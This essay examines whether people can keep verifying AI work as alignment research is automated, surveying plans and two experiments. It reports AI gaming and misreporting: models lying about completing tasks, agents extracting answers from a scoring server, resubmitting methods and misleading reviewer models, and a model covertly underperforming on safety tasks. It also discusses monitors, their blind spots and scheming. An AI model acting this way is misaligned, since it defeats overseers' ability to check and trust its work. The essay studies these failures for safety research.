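# Preserving human ability to verify AI work while automating alignment research

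## What is being automated, and what checking it requires

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to tell whether they do. Alignment concerns a system's motives, not its knowledge or morals. An aligned system can still fail at a task through incompetence, and it can also do harm. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article in the magazine Transformer, gives the example of an AI that is perfectly aligned with a scammer and runs a huge email fraud for them.

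Until recently, people did nearly all of this research themselves. AI companies now hand a growing share of it to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out long tasks on their own, writing and running code. An agent that proposes, runs and writes up alignment experiments with little human direction is called an automated alignment researcher. The companies plan to rely on people to verify these agents' research, which means establishing whether it is correct and whether it supports the conclusion drawn from it. Following one small project from start to finish shows what verification requires.

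### One project, step by step

In a hypothetical project, a company has a coding model that sometimes claims to have completed impossible tasks. This behavior is real. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. An AI agent devises a new training method, tries it on the company's model, and reports that the method cuts deception by two thirds. A human reviewer has to decide whether to believe this report.

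**Choosing the question.** The agent has chosen to reduce false reports of success. To check that choice, the reviewer has to know what counts as deception. A model that reports success because it misread its test results has made a mistake, but one that reports success after correctly noting the failures in its working notes is being deceptive. A training method that fixes only the misreading will reduce false reports without reducing deception.

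**Designing the experiment.** The agent gives the model 400 impossible tasks before the training and the same 400 after it. The reviewer should ask whether any of those tasks were also in the training, and whether a comparison model given the same amount of ordinary training would have improved just as much. Checking the design also requires some knowledge specific to language models. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute give the example of an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which lets the model infer that it is being tested. They think a human researcher would be unlikely to do that. A reviewer used to human mistakes might never look at the file name.

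**Running the experiment.** Before the training, the model falsely reports success on 120 of the 400 tasks (30%). Afterwards it does so on 40 (10%). Checking this step means reading the code and the raw transcripts. Suppose a reviewer does this and finds that the trained model returned a blank reply on 240 tasks, which the original model never did, and that the scoring script counted every blank as honest. Of the 160 replies the trained model did give, 40 were false. The rate of false reports among actual replies therefore fell only from 30% to 25%, which could easily be chance in samples of this size. A reviewer who knows a little statistics and has seen scoring scripts go wrong before might find this in an afternoon, but could not find it from the write-up alone.

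**Interpreting the result.** Suppose the agent repairs the script and the training, runs everything again, and the number really does fall to 10%, with no blanks. The model may have become more honest. It may instead have learned to add "I'm not sure this works" to everything, including tasks it solved, which testing it on a batch of solvable tasks would reveal. Or the training may have taught it to behave well only when a task looks like a test. If the write-up leaves out one of these explanations, nothing in it will show the omission, so the reviewer has to think of the explanation independently and know which further experiment would distinguish it from the others.

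**Judging what the result means for safety.** The reviewer has to judge what 10% on impossible coding tasks implies about whether this model would deceive its users when something serious was at stake. Nobody can measure that directly because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, developers can't safely put a possibly dangerous model where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers instead use proxies, such as honesty tests, readings of a model's internal activity, or trials on weaker models, and somebody has to decide how much the proxy reveals about the real thing. For this, the reviewer relies on experience of the field, mostly on a sense of which results from small tests have held up elsewhere.

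### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and the shortcuts between them

Counting the false reports is close to what researchers call a crisp task, one whose success anybody can check against clear criteria, such as a proof or a test score. Deciding what the count means for safety is a fuzzy task, which has no clear criteria and on which competent experts may disagree. Bowkis and colleagues, who take the distinction from the alignment researcher Jan Leike, treat it as a spectrum. Crisp work usually contains fuzzy decisions, and in this count one of them was whether a blank reply counts as honest.

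Some fuzzy tasks are easy. Nobody can write down the full criteria for telling whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, yet people do it reliably. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement goes wrong systematically. They give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, without good evidence for it. Physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. That delay was tolerable in physics, but in alignment, an over-optimistic verdict could lead people to deploy a misaligned model before anyone found the mistake.

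That verdict is the safety assessment, an estimate, based on all the evidence, of how likely a new model is to be safe. The deception result would be one of many items in it. Putting the assessment together is among the fuzziest tasks in research, because it requires weighing each item and noticing which items depend on one another. Ten results that share a single doubtful assumption are worth much less than ten independent ones.

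Crisp tasks have their own weakness, reward hacking, which means raising a score by a shortcut that defeats the score's purpose. Transformer notes that researchers have observed it in leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the deception project, training that rewards the coding model for fewer false reports might well teach it to return blanks. And if the research agent's reward depends on how far false reports fall, the agent scores better by leaving the faulty script unfixed. So even when the number is easy to check, someone has to ask whether it still measures what it was meant to.

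Reviewers can use scalable oversight, a set of methods in which AI helps people judge work they could not judge alone. Some of these methods break a large question into smaller ones that a person can answer. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other, so the person may only have to judge the point that decides the question. A simpler method is an AI checker that reads the agent's code and flags the blank replies. There is evidence that such checkers find real errors, at least in software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a retrospective analysis of past incidents on the company's claude.ai service. It found that automated review by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind those incidents before they reached users, even though skilled engineers had written the code and missed those bugs.

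AI help does not remove the need for judgement, though. When a safety assessment is broken into parts, one part will be a question like "how relevant is this experiment to that model?", which the reviewer of the deception project was already stuck on. Bowkis and colleagues think the method is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but how far that holds in alignment research is, in their view, an open question.

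### Good work, good checking and good checkers

When somebody says that automated research is going well, they might mean any of the following:

- The AI's work is good, in that few of its reports contain serious errors.
- People judge the work well with AI help.
- People judge it well alone. This is their unaided ability, meaning how well they verify work without AI assistance.

These can move in different directions. The catch rate, the share of the errors present that a reviewer finds, is a useful measure of the two human abilities. In the invented figures below, an AI checker reviews every report first, and a human then reads the ones it passed.

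| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Reports written by AI | 500 | 1,000 |
| Reports with a serious error | 100 (20%) | 100 (10%) |
| Errors the AI checker catches | 50 | 90 |
| Errors the reviewer catches among the rest | 30 of 50 (60%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Errors caught in total | 80 | 93 |

By the third year, the AI's error rate has halved. With AI help, the reviewer catches 93% of errors, up from 80%. The totals don't show that the reviewer's unaided ability to catch errors has halved.

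If the checker's catch rate is *a*, the reviewer's unaided catch rate is *u*, and the reviewer does as well on the errors the checker misses as on any others, then the share of errors that both miss is (1 − *a*)(1 − *u*). That share is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, in the first year and 0.1 × 0.7, or 7%, in the third. It falls because the checker's miss rate drops to a fifth of what it was, while the reviewer's rises by only three quarters. The assumption probably overstates how well the reviewer does, since the errors that a good checker misses are likely to be the harder ones.

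The decline in reviewers' unaided skill would matter little if the checker's misses were scattered at random and the checker were always available, since the pair now catches 93 errors where it used to catch 80. But Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems that share training data and weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) to share errors as well. Suppose twenty of the flawed reports contain a mistake that the checker cannot detect because it came out of the same training as the agent that made the mistake. The reviewer would effectively have to find those twenty mistakes unaided. The first-year reviewer would find twelve of them and the third-year reviewer six.

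To measure whether the checker catches 90% of errors, someone has to know which errors it missed, either by planting errors beforehand or by finding them without the checker. If a company's staff can judge research only with the checker's help, they can't use the second method.

The table shows only that the pattern is possible. Experiments are needed to find out whether reviewers' unaided ability falls like this. Alignment research has no agreed measure even for the quality of the AI's own work. The researchers Transformer asked knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is fit to do safety research independently.

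### How far automation has gone

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to the company's codebase before February 2025 and more than 80% of it by May 2026. By September 2026 the share had passed 90%, according to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026).

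Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of AI research and development AI itself performs. In August, Claude led 26% of that work at the company, collaborated on more than 90%, and ran none of the measured work fully autonomously, according to Reuters's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Leading here means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. The share Claude led was under 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same figures (Reuters gives 1% in March).

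The 26% figure is itself a piece of AI work that somebody has to check. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation. The figure also covers all of the company's AI research and development, with no separate number for alignment. The closest substitute is a figure for computing power. Reuters reported that in a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research, but 12% of the computing power for research carried out by AI. Computing power is a poor measure of effort because safety research often needs little of it, but these figures give no reason to think that safety work has been spared from automation.

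Automation has gone furthest in the middle of a research project, where experiments are carried out. Anthropic says Claude already matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue. The company says people are still better, for now, at choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust and recognising a dead end. These are mostly fuzzy tasks, and people face more of them as output grows.

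People have usually developed that kind of judgement by doing the work that agents are now taking over. A reviewer who suspects the scoring script, for example, has probably written a bad one before. Anthropic says that its newcomers carry out tasks others have specified, more experienced staff design the approach, and only the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. One Anthropic employee has said that "it's now been ~5 months since I last wrote any code myself".

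Scientists already referee experiments they had no part in, and a good referee catches a lot. But referees also run experiments of their own. Automating alignment research raises the question of whether people can keep checking work they no longer do.

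## Where plans to automate alignment research rely on human judgement

The main plans for automating alignment research all require a person to decide at some step whether the AI's work is good. They differ in where that step comes and what the person has to know.

One empirical question, from the deception project, is whether a new training method reduces the coding model's false reports of success. A conceptual question is whether a model that behaves honestly in every test its developers can run will stay honest once it is much more capable than they are. Experiments can give hints about the conceptual question, but nobody can run the decisive experiment before needing the answer.

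### The first plans

Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, proposed in 2022 that researchers build a "minimal viable product" instead of trying to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. This would be an AI system just good and trustworthy enough to speed up alignment research, and researchers would use it to align more capable systems. He thought the field had plenty of ideas but too few people to pursue them, and that AI could supply the labour.

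OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, made this the company's strategy. They believed evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it", so they expected human researchers to move gradually from doing research to reviewing the AI's. They also expected AI to help with the reviewing, and had some evidence that it could. In a summarisation task, people who read a model's critical comments found 50% more flaws in the summaries. But the three warned that such help could amplify subtle biases in the AI assistant.

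In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to carry out the plan. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). The team aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and, within four years, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than people). It planned to use scalable oversight in training, search the resulting model automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal activity, and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI added in a footnote that a solution had to convince the machine learning and safety community, so human experts would make the final judgement.

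In Daniel Filan's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said he wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, which would multiply output by up to a thousand. People would judge, for example, whether a direction the AI proposed looked better than any they could have thought of themselves. If a team's output rises a hundredfold and its total review time stays the same, a reviewer who used to spend four hours on a project gets less than two and a half minutes. At a thousandfold, the reviewer gets about 14 seconds. Leike accepted that nobody could look at all of the work, and hoped that AI assistance would make up the difference.

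OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 in May 2024, after Leike and his co-lead Ilya Sutskever had left. The team had never received anything close to the promised computing power, according to the half-dozen sources Kahn interviewed for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power...* (2024). OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. One source said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or something else. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the programme ended long before anyone could find out whether people can check an automated researcher's work.

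### Is judging research easier than producing it?

Leike's optimism rests largely on the idea that evaluation is easier than generation. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he calls this a very general principle that also holds for alignment research. It is true of many things. Solving an equation can be hard, but anyone can check a solution by putting the numbers back in. A researcher can also recognize a good idea in a paper even if they couldn't have come up with it.

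Checking work is not always easier than producing it. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives an example from computer science. It is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Leike, in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, mentions that encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. He still thinks that checking is easier than producing in academic research, including alignment.

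He also makes the indirect argument that if people can't recognise a good alignment proposal when an AI writes it, they can't recognise one that a human writes either, and then the field is stuck with or without automation. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), points out that reviewers usually have good evidence that a human colleague was trying to get the work right. They may have less such evidence about an AI, so they have to catch more of the problems by checking the work itself.

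Even if proposals are easy to check, the checking may also be too inaccurate when an AI produces many of them. Leike imagined picking the best of a hundred, or even a million, AI-generated ideas. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are good, and a reviewer approves 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. The reviewer then approves 9 good proposals and about 50 bad ones, so roughly 85% of the approved proposals are bad. Good proposals would outnumber bad ones only if the reviewer approved fewer than 1 in 110 of the bad ones.

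Training can make the bad proposals harder to spot. A reader commenting on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike's original proposal, objected that selecting for strategies that look promising to a human reviewer also rewards strategies that mislead the reviewer. In a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin, Leike made the related point that rewarding an AI according to human judgement trains it to avoid the mistakes people would find, whereas developers want it to avoid all mistakes.

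The principle still looks fairly good for the empirical question. Inventing a training method and running the experiments might take a person weeks, while a reviewer with the code and the transcripts can find the blank replies in an afternoon. For the conceptual question, suppose an AI writes twenty pages arguing that the model will stay honest because lying takes extra effort, which training tends to remove. A reviewer can read this in an hour, and following the argument is easier than inventing it. But to check whether the argument is right, the reviewer has to work out whether training removes lying in general or only the lies that testers catch, which is most of the original question.

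### Delegating what you don't understand

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), the alignment researcher John Wentworth says he thinks the main bottleneck is the person delegating the work. The post opens with *The Expert*, a comedy sketch in which a client asks for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. The expert explains that this is impossible, but the client doesn't understand. Wentworth thinks the sketch is optimistic because it includes a real expert. A client this ignorant could easily hire someone whose work only looks right, and since the client wouldn't notice the failure, nobody would try to fix it.

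In Wentworth's example from AI, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of an action the model has just proposed. A colleague examines the model's internal activity and finds that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive anybody, so they can trust the answer. But a model that is only continuing a text has not assessed the outcome. Wentworth guesses that this mistake would be obvious to at least 30% of the people who want to hand alignment over to AI, and he expects real mistakes to be subtler.

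Better software could prevent some of these mistakes, but its designers would have to know which mistakes to prevent. Wentworth therefore advises anyone who hopes to delegate alignment research to get better at it themselves. He expects someone who understands the research somewhat better to miss somewhat fewer errors. If he is right, reviewers who lose some of their expertise should miss more.

Leike described an example of the problem to Filan. In a preliminary experiment, people who couldn't code tried to find problems in code with an AI assistant's help, and "didn't even know how to ask the right questions". They were complete outsiders, so the experiment is only weak evidence about experts who are out of practice.

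A later review under Wentworth's post defends delegation. The reviewer argues that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, so a cautious client can still benefit from an expert, especially if developers train the AI to explain itself as usefully as possible. The reviewer also acknowledges that people who can't judge alignment research can't tell whether this training has worked in that field.

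Leike and Wentworth could both be right, because checking may take less time and originality than doing the work but still require much of the same knowledge. In the deception project that knowledge is fairly common, since plenty of programmers have written a scoring script, but nobody yet has the knowledge the conceptual question requires. Wentworth doubts that anyone will soon be a real expert in aligning AI that is significantly smarter than people, because there is no such system to learn from.

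### Deciding when to stop checking

In February 2025 the AI safety researcher Clymer asked when developers could safely let AI take over from human researchers altogether. He defines this takeover as the point when AI agents do most of a company's AI research and human oversight has little effect on safety, even if people still officially approve everything. He imagines agents completing 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day, as much as 5,000 people do in eight-hour days, at which point a researcher's approval is only a formality.

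Clymer would accept the handover if the agents were both more capable and more trustworthy than the people they replaced. To test capability, a developer could leave the safety research of 2024 out of an AI's training data and see whether the AI rediscovers it. Trustworthiness is harder to test, because an AI might behave well only until the handover. One of Clymer's suggestions is to have AI agents research whether the handover is safe, log everything they do, and let people read samples of the logs. A reviewer would look at one of the agents' main arguments, ask whether they had considered a certain objection, and find where they had dealt with it in the logs.

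That method depends on the reviewer thinking of the objection. A good reviewer has a fairly standard list of objections to an experiment like the one on false reports, but there is no such list for the conceptual question. The developer can't avoid that question, because the decision to hand over depends on whether agents that behaved well in tests will continue to do so.

Clymer also argues against keeping people in charge of checking forever. Human overseers make mistakes, leak secrets and contribute to alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to warnings because there are too many of them. If the agents meet both conditions, removing the people makes the research safer. On this view, human skill matters most before the handover, when someone has to establish whether the conditions hold.

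### Checking the work and checking its source

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that made it. A reader might evaluate a string theory textbook by working through its claims, or by relying on peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it. Most real checking combines the two. For example, a manager's code review may be good enough to catch honest mistakes but not bugs an employee has hidden on purpose, so the manager also needs some reason to think the employee isn't hiding any.

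Evaluating an AI's process means studying how it behaves across many tasks or examining its internal activity. Suppose people can grade physics problems of difficulty one and two, but not three. They can train an AI on the first level and test it on the second, which gives them some evidence about how it will perform on the third.

Carlsmith then sorts research by how people evaluate it:

- In "number go up" work, they ask whether a clear measurement improved.
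- In normal science, they interpret experiments and test the interpretation with further ones, or check the mathematics.
- In conceptual research, they can only think and argue about it.

Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research here, because people could check its mathematics and predictions. A lot of alignment research is normal science by this definition. Carlsmith's examples include an experiment that found language models trained on insecure code became misaligned in other ways. His examples of conceptual work include the early proposals for AI debate, descriptions of how AI could become dangerous, and overall safety strategies. He thinks people have a strong record of judging normal science and a weak one in fields like philosophy and futurism, where disagreements last much longer.

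This is why he wants to automate empirical alignment research first. Developers could then run an enormous number of experiments on methods of evaluating research and use the best methods on conceptual work, a sequence he calls a "one-two punch" in a talk at Anthropic, *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*. In one such experiment, they might keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other specialities can reach those results with its help.

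These plans are weakest where they move from questions with known answers to questions without them. Carlsmith doubts that a crowd of untrained online workers could evaluate new string theory, even if the task were split into small pieces and they could listen to AIs debate it. He thinks expert physicists might be just as lost with superhuman string theory, though he is aiming only for AI at the level of top human experts. Another risk is that a scheming AI, one that secretly works against its developers to gain power, could do honest work wherever people can check it. A comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that research on making AI more capable is eventually judged by an objective measure, such as revenue, while alignment research depends on human judgement that may be faulty.

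Carlsmith's plan needs a competent experimental scientist to check the experiment on false reports. It also needs someone who can judge whether an evaluation method that worked on string theory also works on predictions about future AI, which is itself a conceptual judgement, before the AI's answer to the conceptual question can be used. Carlsmith accepts that even the safety assessment of the automated researcher would be partly conceptual work, but he is cautiously optimistic that people could do it without much AI help.

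### Why tests don't replace the argument

*Automation collapse*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, challenges plans that rely on testing. Suppose an AI invents a new method for training safe models, and people run safety tests on a model trained with it instead of studying the method itself. If the model passes, they still need a reason to think that an unsafe model would have failed.

People can justify trusting the models an AI researcher produces by working out what the AI did and why it should produce safe models, but that means checking the AI's reasoning after all. Or they can argue that the whole arrangement, including the AI researcher, its working environment and the tests, would catch an unsafe result, but that takes the same safety work as a method designed by humans. The supposedly automated plan has then "collapsed" into a human-written one. It may still be a good plan,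 and a much faster one, but it still has the known problems. For example, people may be so consistently wrong about something that asking them again in a different way doesn't help.

For example, the fall in false reports from 30% to 10% is an observation, and the claim that the model has become more honest is an argument about it. A reviewer can test that argument with more experiments, such as giving the model tasks that it can solve. The reviewer has much less evidence for judging the conceptual question, because the tests can't provide a reason to believe that passing them means the future model is safe.

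Checking the AI's reasoning is a bigger job, because people have to judge unfamiliar algorithms, new kinds of experiment and the arguments connecting them. The post gives the example of an AI that searches through rewordings of a harmless request until one makes a mostly well-behaved model misbehave, then presents the result as evidence that the model is misaligned. A reviewer can dismiss this evidence only by understanding in detail how the AI produced it. The post therefore advises developers to decide beforehand what standard of evidence they will require and who will check it.

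I would not take this as a refutation of Carlsmith.

Automated experiments could supply most of the evidence that a safety argument needs, but no matter how many are run, someone still has to make the argument and judge whether the evidence supports it.

### The plans of 2026

Leike, who now works at Anthropic, thinks the automated alignment researcher is close. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he expects people to be able to read and understand the work of a human-level automated researcher, because "it's our domain of expertise after all". He also reports there that Claude now writes almost all of the research code and does most of the transcript reading. In the deception project, the reviewer found the blank replies by reading code and transcripts. So the plan relies on people's expertise while giving Claude some of the work in which they have used it.

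Leike wants to reduce the need for judgement by making progress measurable. In automated auditing, for instance, one AI tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another AI grades the result. Where no measure exists, researchers could write a scoring guide and keep revising it until it is hard to cheat. They could also let AI agents try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results several times. This approach suits the empirical question well. A scoring guide for arguments about much more capable models would be harder to write, because nobody knows which arguments are right. Leike concedes that his team has made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although its research on scalable oversight focused on them for much of 2025.

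A reader replying to the post objects that apparently crisp work involves fuzzy judgement throughout, for example in deciding what to plot or which patterns to mention. Like Bowkis and colleagues, the reader also expects closely related models to share errors, so having them replicate one another's results may not reveal them.

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, published by the research organisation Forethought in November, Cotton-Barratt (2026) instead separates empirical and conceptual research from direct alignment work. Direct work means making a particular system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data. He counts choosing what to measure as conceptual research, although researchers usually do it while designing experiments and often find it the hardest part.

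Cotton-Barratt expects empirical work to be automated without special effort, because it needs much the same abilities as research on making AI more capable. He expects conceptual work to be harder to automate, because it offers no verifiable sign of progress. He therefore sees more value in better specifying what the automated experiments should measure. In the deception project, agents would run all the comparisons, and a person would decide beforehand what counts as a false report and how to handle blank replies. For the conceptual question, someone would have to say what measurement on today's models, if any, would be informative about a much more capable one.

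The plans compare as follows. Most of them leave the skills in the last column unstated.

| Plan | What AI takes over | Who checks, and how | Skill the check assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike and OpenAI, 2022 | Eventually almost all the thinking in alignment research | Researchers review the AI's work with AI help | Recognising good research that someone else has done |
| Superalignment, 2023 | 99% to 99.9% of tasks | Researchers judge proposed directions, automated searches look for misalignment, and the wider field judges the evidence | A sense of which directions are promising, and of what the searches could miss |
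| Clymer, 2025 | All the remaining safety work, after a handover | Developers test the agents and sample their logs before the handover | Thinking of objections, and judging whether good behaviour will last |
| Carlsmith, 2025 | Empirical research first, then conceptual research | Scientists check the experiments, then use the evaluation methods that did best in them | Interpreting experiments, and judging whether a method carries over to questions without known answers |
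| Leike, 2026 | Most research work, starting with engineering and measurable problems | Researchers read the work, and AI auditors test the models | Up-to-date expertise in alignment, and noticing when a measure has stopped working |
| Cotton-Barratt, 2026 | Empirical research first, with conceptual and direct work harder to hand over | People specify what the experiments should measure | Knowing which measurements would reveal misalignment |

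## What automated researchers have produced, and how people checked it

In 2026 Anthropic published two experiments that follow Leike's plan fairly closely. People chose a measurable problem, AI agents did the research, and people decided which results to believe, with a lot of help from other AI systems. In both experiments, the agents outscored human researchers, and some of the agents cheated.

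### April: a weak teacher and a strong student

If AI becomes more capable than people, people will have to train it using judgements that are worse than its own. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues imitated this situation with two language models. A small model, standing in for people, labelled training examples and made some mistakes. A larger model then learned from those labels, a setup researchers call weak-to-strong supervision. Ideally, the larger model works out what the labels were meant to teach and ends up better than the small model.

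The experiment scored each training method by the "performance gap recovered":

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the task is to pick the better of two chat replies. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 64.6% has recovered 0.23 of the gap between teacher and ceiling, and one that reaches 79.4% has recovered 0.97.

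Those scores are from the experiment, but the accuracies are invented. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, 800 hours in total, and scored 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that each copy began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. The copies shared code and findings through a forum. Without the separate suggestions, they all settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score.

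The comparison favours the agents in three ways. The two people tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent their own. Seven eight-hour days for two people is 112 hours, about a seventh of the time the agents had. The agents could also submit as many sets of predictions as they liked to the scoring server, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test.

The methods had mixed results elsewhere. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. Their second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse, because it relied on the larger model's untrained guesses, which were poor for code. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. There is no evidence yet that the methods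 work at scale, but this result isn't strong evidence that they fail, because Wen and colleagues tried only one idea and suspect that their way of getting the model's opinions was too crude.

The agents also found shortcuts. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the larger model choose that answer. On the coding task, where the model had to predict whether a program was correct, agents ran the program against tests. Some extracted correct answers from the scoring server by submitting the same predictions twice with one answer changed, since the submission with the higher score must contain the right answer. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

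People detected and disqualified these entries, but none of the authors had predicted the shortcuts. When the authors patched the system, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours. Testing on harder or different questions is a standard way to expose shortcuts, but it wasn't reliable. Some methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on the new questions, presumably because those contained the same patterns.

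A high score from always choosing the most common answer is measured correctly but worthless here, because the teacher played no part. A reviewer can only find that out by understanding the method. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took them far less time than proposing them would have, which supports Leike's view that judging research is easier than producing it. But these reviewers had built the test environment, and two of them had just spent a week working on the same problem by hand. Wen and colleagues also expect agents to produce ideas that are hard to verify if developers reward only outcomes, and they suggest training agents to make their work legible.

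### August: ten alignment failures

The second experiment covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), making things up, and obeying disguised harmful requests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave each failure to a team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents, which tried to train it out of a small open model. Each agent read the earlier results, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours. The teams proposed 1,601 methods in all.

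Each team's score combined three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests. The program calculated what fraction of the gap to a perfect result the training had closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of those fractions. A method that closes 50%, 50% and 0% of the gaps therefore scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would be 33%. This stops an agent from doing well by ignoring the hardest test.

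The best deception method closed 82% of the distance. For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and these methods reduced misbehaviour in nearly all audits with Petri. In these audits, one AI model invents situations meant to provoke a failure, and a judge model rates the worst thing the tested model does.

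For comparison, 28 researchers who had each published on at least one of the failures wrote 30 proposals covering seven of them, with up to eight hours for each proposal. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't see results or revise their proposals, whereas each team of agents had about 150 scored attempts. For three of the seven failures, no human proposal both scored above zero and passed the checks on the model's general abilities. Since failing on one benchmark is enough for a zero, many of these proposals might have succeeded with just a second try.

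The best of 150 noisy scores is also too high on average. If 150 methods were all equally good and the noise in each score had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would typically be about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison between people and agents.

For a fairer test of what people add, the researchers started 30 new runs from the human proposals and 30 without them. The human proposals made no measurable difference on these clearly defined problems, although Anthropic lists choosing what to work on among the things people still do better than Claude. All the agents had read the published literature, so they were still building on human ideas. The researchers contributed mainly by deciding which failures to study, choosing the benchmarks and designing the checks.

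In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early checkpoint (a version saved partway through training) of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with roughly 2,400 examples, brought the checkpoint to 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. The 65% score is impressive for so little data, although the checkpoint had already had some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also working directly to raise the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

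### What the August checks can miss

Before training, each agent wrote a short paper describing its method, its data and why it expected the method to work. The system locked the paper and later posted it unchanged next to the score, so the agent couldn't make up an explanation after seeing the result. However, the agent had seen earlier results and could fit its explanation to those. A good score also doesn't confirm the explanation. The paper for the best deception method predicts that the model will learn to respond to whether a statement is true, and not just to contradict whatever it reads. Showing that the model learned this takes further experiments. A locked paper can also accurately describe a bad design. In the deception project described earlier, the agent could have written beforehand that it would count replies falsely claiming success, and the blank replies would still have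 passed as honest.

One copy of Opus 4.8 checked that each method used no benchmark data and no training data from a stronger model. Another compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in anything important. After each run, another monitor searched the full record, including the agent's written reasoning, and Opus 4.8 reviewed whatever it flagged. These checks confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases the agent had imitated a benchmark's format in its training data, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewing model. Some cases involved more than one of these. One of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

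The 39 cases are only those the monitors caught. If the monitors caught 80% of cheating, there were about 49 cases, and if they caught 40%, there were about 98. Chen and colleagues don't report a catch rate. The agents often stated their intentions outright and, according to the paper, weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Because the agents and their main monitors were the same model, they may also share blind spots.

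These monitors look for agents that cheat to raise a score, so they could miss one that deliberately does poor work. In the August experiment, a deliberately mediocre method would simply have ranked low. The post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) cites a report by OpenAI that its model GPT-6 Astra had covertly underperformed on safety research tasks.

File permissions stopped the agents from reading the hidden benchmarks, so they could not have memorised the answers. But each hidden benchmark tests for the same kind of failure as the visible ones. A model that no longer lies under pressure may still lie when told to, and Chen and colleagues treat these as separate problems. For power seeking, the hidden test used more games from a benchmark the agents were already working on.

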